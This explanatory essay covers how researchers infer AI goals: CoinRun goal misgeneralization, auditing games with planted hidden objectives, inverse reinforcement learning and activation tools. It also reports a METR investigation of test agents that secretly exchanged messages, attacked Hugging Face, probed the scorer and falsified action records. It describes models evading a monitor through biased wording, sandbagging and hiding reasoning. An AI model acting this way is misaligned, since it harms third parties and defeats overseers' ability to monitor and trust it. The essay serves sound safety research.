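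In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agents ran right and got the coin. An agent whose goal was to get the coin would play these levels the same way as one whose goal was to reach the wall or just to keep moving right. This is the usual ambiguity in reward inference, except that here the observers had chosen the reward themselves.

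To separate the explanations, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so they hadn't lost their skill at the game. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new environment acts capably but seems to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

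A single missed coin can be strong evidence that an agent isn't seeking coins. Suppose an agent that seeks coins picks up a displaced coin 90% of the time, and one that ignores coins runs into it by accident 30% of the time. If both kinds of agent are equally likely at first, one missed coin raises the probability that the agent ignores coins from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

Such accidents mean that a test also needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a program that always moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, which may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

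Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent's goal is to reach the wall or just to move right. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggested that the goal was to move right. But the networks had two parts, which had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chose the actions, had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, had also learned a location. An observer trying to infer the whole network's goal would get a different answer depending on which part they examined.

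Small differences in training can change the objective an agent learns. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. When the coin is at the far right, such an agent could look just like one that ignores coins.

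An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one was useful. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Anyone watching the training games would have thought the agents collected keys only to open chests.

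These tests worked because the researchers could rearrange the game and had a short list of rival objectives. They accept that other objectives might also fit the agents' behaviour. They also propose a way to check whether an agent has a goal at all, which they assumed in the maze experiments. The observer compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. The observer tries to identify the reward only if the first probability is higher.

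### Finding an objective that someone planted

Auditors of a language model rarely have a short list of possible objectives to check, so it's hard to tell whether they have found everything. To test whether an audit works, researchers can plant an objective and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

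Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to tell how often. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. One failure is also too little evidence to tell which kind of access auditors need. Even if the team that failed had been the only one with less access, there would be a one in four chance of that team being the one to fail by luck alone. The same teams can't repeat the game because they now know the answer. In another auditing game, auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to the models' replies alone wasn't enough.

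Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another encouraged users to become emotionally attached to it. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. Many readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker method and a stronger one.

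The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses every time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus unusual ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
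| Conversation plus reports from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus an adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator sometimes performed worse with extra evidence, because it relied too much on the automated reports and stopped exploring for itself. One report clearly described a model that became more and more cheerful during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. Models with the honesty adjustment often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

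The helper model probably did well because the hardest part was thinking of the right situation to test. Some versions of the tested model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When one tool made the tested model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against confessing.

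Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which combination best resembles future models, so none of these figures is a good estimate of how often an audit of a new system would succeed.

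An investigator could also succeed without identifying a goal. Someone who finds that a model always flatters users has described part of its policy. The model might flatter them to gain approval, to bring them back, or out of habit, and the scoring didn't require the investigator to say which.

### When beliefs and desires are both unknown

Smith and colleagues explain why that last step is so hard for language models. An agent acts on what it wants and believes, so an observer who knows two of its desires, beliefs and actions can often work out the third. With AI models, the observer usually sees only the actions.

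Suppose a model fails a test that it seems able to pass. Each of these explanations fits:

| What the model wants | What it believes |
|---|---|
| To give the right answers | Its wrong answers are right |
| To enter public use | A high score would delay its release |
| To follow its instructions | The instructions ask it to play a beginner |

An observer who sees a model fail a test can infer little about its aims without knowing what it believed or wanted. If the observer knew that the model thought its answers were right, they could conclude that the failure was an ordinary error. If they knew that the model wanted above all to be released to the public, they would consider deliberate failure much more likely.

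The same difficulty exists with people, but observers start out knowing much more. In the food-truck experiment, participants could infer the student's false belief because they knew that he wanted lunch. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at an animal's goal in most situations. Human observers also share needs and feelings with the people they watch, and can ask themselves what they would want in the same position.

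Nobody has such a list of drives for language models, and researchers disagree about whether the models have any. A model doesn't necessarily want what its training rewarded. Evolution shaped animals to reproduce, but an animal looking for food isn't thinking about having descendants. The CoinRun agents are a simple case, since they pursued something other than what their training rewarded.

A model's beliefs are also less stable than a person's. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. An observer who assumed that it still believed it was Gemini would have counted its answers as lies.

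A chatbot also offers little behaviour apart from speech. If a man says the fridge is empty and then goes to it for a sandwich, his action shows that he believed there was food in it. But when a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which write software or use other tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

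A model that deceives a monitor may not have planned to. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities when it summarised loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding its bias, or it might just have acquired a habit of using harsher words for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want further tests.

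One test is to tell the model that nobody will check its summaries. If it was hiding the bias, it might then mention nationality openly. But this test of the model's aims assumes that it believes what it is told. Even if it does, it might still leave out nationality from habit.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer what a language model's training had rewarded. They took small models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained a second version of each to write less toxic text. The rewards came from a program that scores toxicity, so the researchers knew the true reward.

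The method works in steps:

1. Give both versions the same prompts and collect their completions, each about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) long.
2. Describe each completion by a list of numerical features taken from the model's own representation of the text.
3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features.
4. Treat each pair as a choice in favour of the retrained version's completion, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model.
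5. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each set of weights.

The researchers divided the data into five rounds and began each round with the probabilities from the one before. The range of plausible weights narrowed every time. They then trained the original model on the inferred rewards to see whether they had the intended effect. The reward from the first round produced repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words but didn't make sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

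Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. In the helpfulness test, the inferred reward scored the retrained version's reply higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a model eight times as large made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can recover a usable version of a training reward from a model's replies. Bou and colleagues also present the method as a way to verify what language models are truly trying to achieve. But the experiment compares the inferred reward with the training reward, and the CoinRun agents show that a model's own objective can differ from both. On CoinRun's training levels, an observer using inverse reinforcement learning would find that a reward for reaching the coin explains the agent's behaviour just as well as a reward for moving right.

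The narrowing range of weights doesn't rule out this kind of error, because the range could narrow even if no weighted sum of the features described what the model is doing. The method did give useful warnings about unfamiliar text, since its uncertainty rose almost exactly in line with a text's distance from the data the method had learned from. It can't give an auditor a similar warning when the formula itself is wrong.

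Bou and colleagues also treat each reply as a single decision. This avoids the ambiguity of rewards spread over several steps, but it can't represent an objective that a model pursues gradually. For example, a model whose objective is to make a user attached to it might write replies that each look harmless.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Besides reading a language model's replies, researchers can record and alter all of its activations, the large sets of numbers it computes while processing text. This might let them distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as Alice's two possible reasons for staying in the poker game.

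In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that used activations helped less than the best prompting tools. For the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

One of the more successful cases involved models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Through ordinary conversation, the investigator found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Using these features, the investigator found the behaviour in eight runs. The features identified regulation as the topic, but the investigator still had to question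 the model to find out which side it took. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 runs.

In another case, features related to programming competitions were a fairly direct clue that a model cheated on programming tests, but the investigator missed the connection and asked general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have done better, so the low scores partly reflect how well one small model used the tools. On the other hand, these models may have been unusually easy to interpret. Training on a single narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activity. An objective that developed over the whole of training might be more spread out.

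Another common method is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect, for example, deception. Training a probe requires examples already correctly labelled as honest or deceptive, so researchers again face the problem of deciding what the model believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues add that a probe can work in new situations only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives.

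A model could reliably act as if it had a goal without representing that goal anywhere. Similarly, a chess program may often make discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program may have no part that represents discovered attacks, because each one can result from its search for good moves. Failing to find a goal in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

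Finding a representation of a goal doesn't fully settle the question either. The critic in CoinRun had learned a location that the actor wasn't heading for, so a researcher who looked only at the critic could have predicted the wrong behaviour. To show that a representation is the model's goal, researchers would also need to show that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Such evidence can decide between explanations, but someone has to think of them and describe them precisely first.

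### The motive for a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents attacked. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

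METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the program that scored their work operated, rather than to steal the answers. Part of the evidence was that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that the tasks asked for. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so somebody else's solution would have been of little use.

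The agents still wanted to know about the scorer because they wrongly believed it would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they had. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have struggled to explain their interest in it, just as one who assumed that the student knew the truck was absent would have struggled to explain the walk round the building.

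The investigators knew about this belief because they could read the agents' private reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working on a task, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another. An AI model sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Here are six of its seven categories:

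| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the model chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR considers these two motives hard to separate, since an agent could want the records for purposes other than copying a solution. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, each group would contain about 45% of the agents.

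METR stated the conclusion cautiously and said it hadn't had time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the classifications, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The evidence is therefore strong that most of these agents were interested in the scorer, but weaker that this was their main reason for attacking.

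The chains of thought were probably better evidence than the messages, because the agents weren't writing them for an audience. In one respect, they may even have been better than the record of the agents' actions, which some agents learned to falsify. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all those the investigators found were small tests. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't see it. But Smith and colleagues warn that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision, and that future models may learn to leave deceptive plans out of it.

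The agents may also not have had one clear main motive. Many couldn't explain how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting to share. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task or ethically wrong, but this rarely stopped them.

The transcripts give less evidence about any lasting values behind these goals. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and a few described this as altruistic. They may have cared about the other agents, or they may have treated the others' requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so helping could also have been a habit from training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same agents in situations where each one predicts different behaviour. METR couldn't do this with the research model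 behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.
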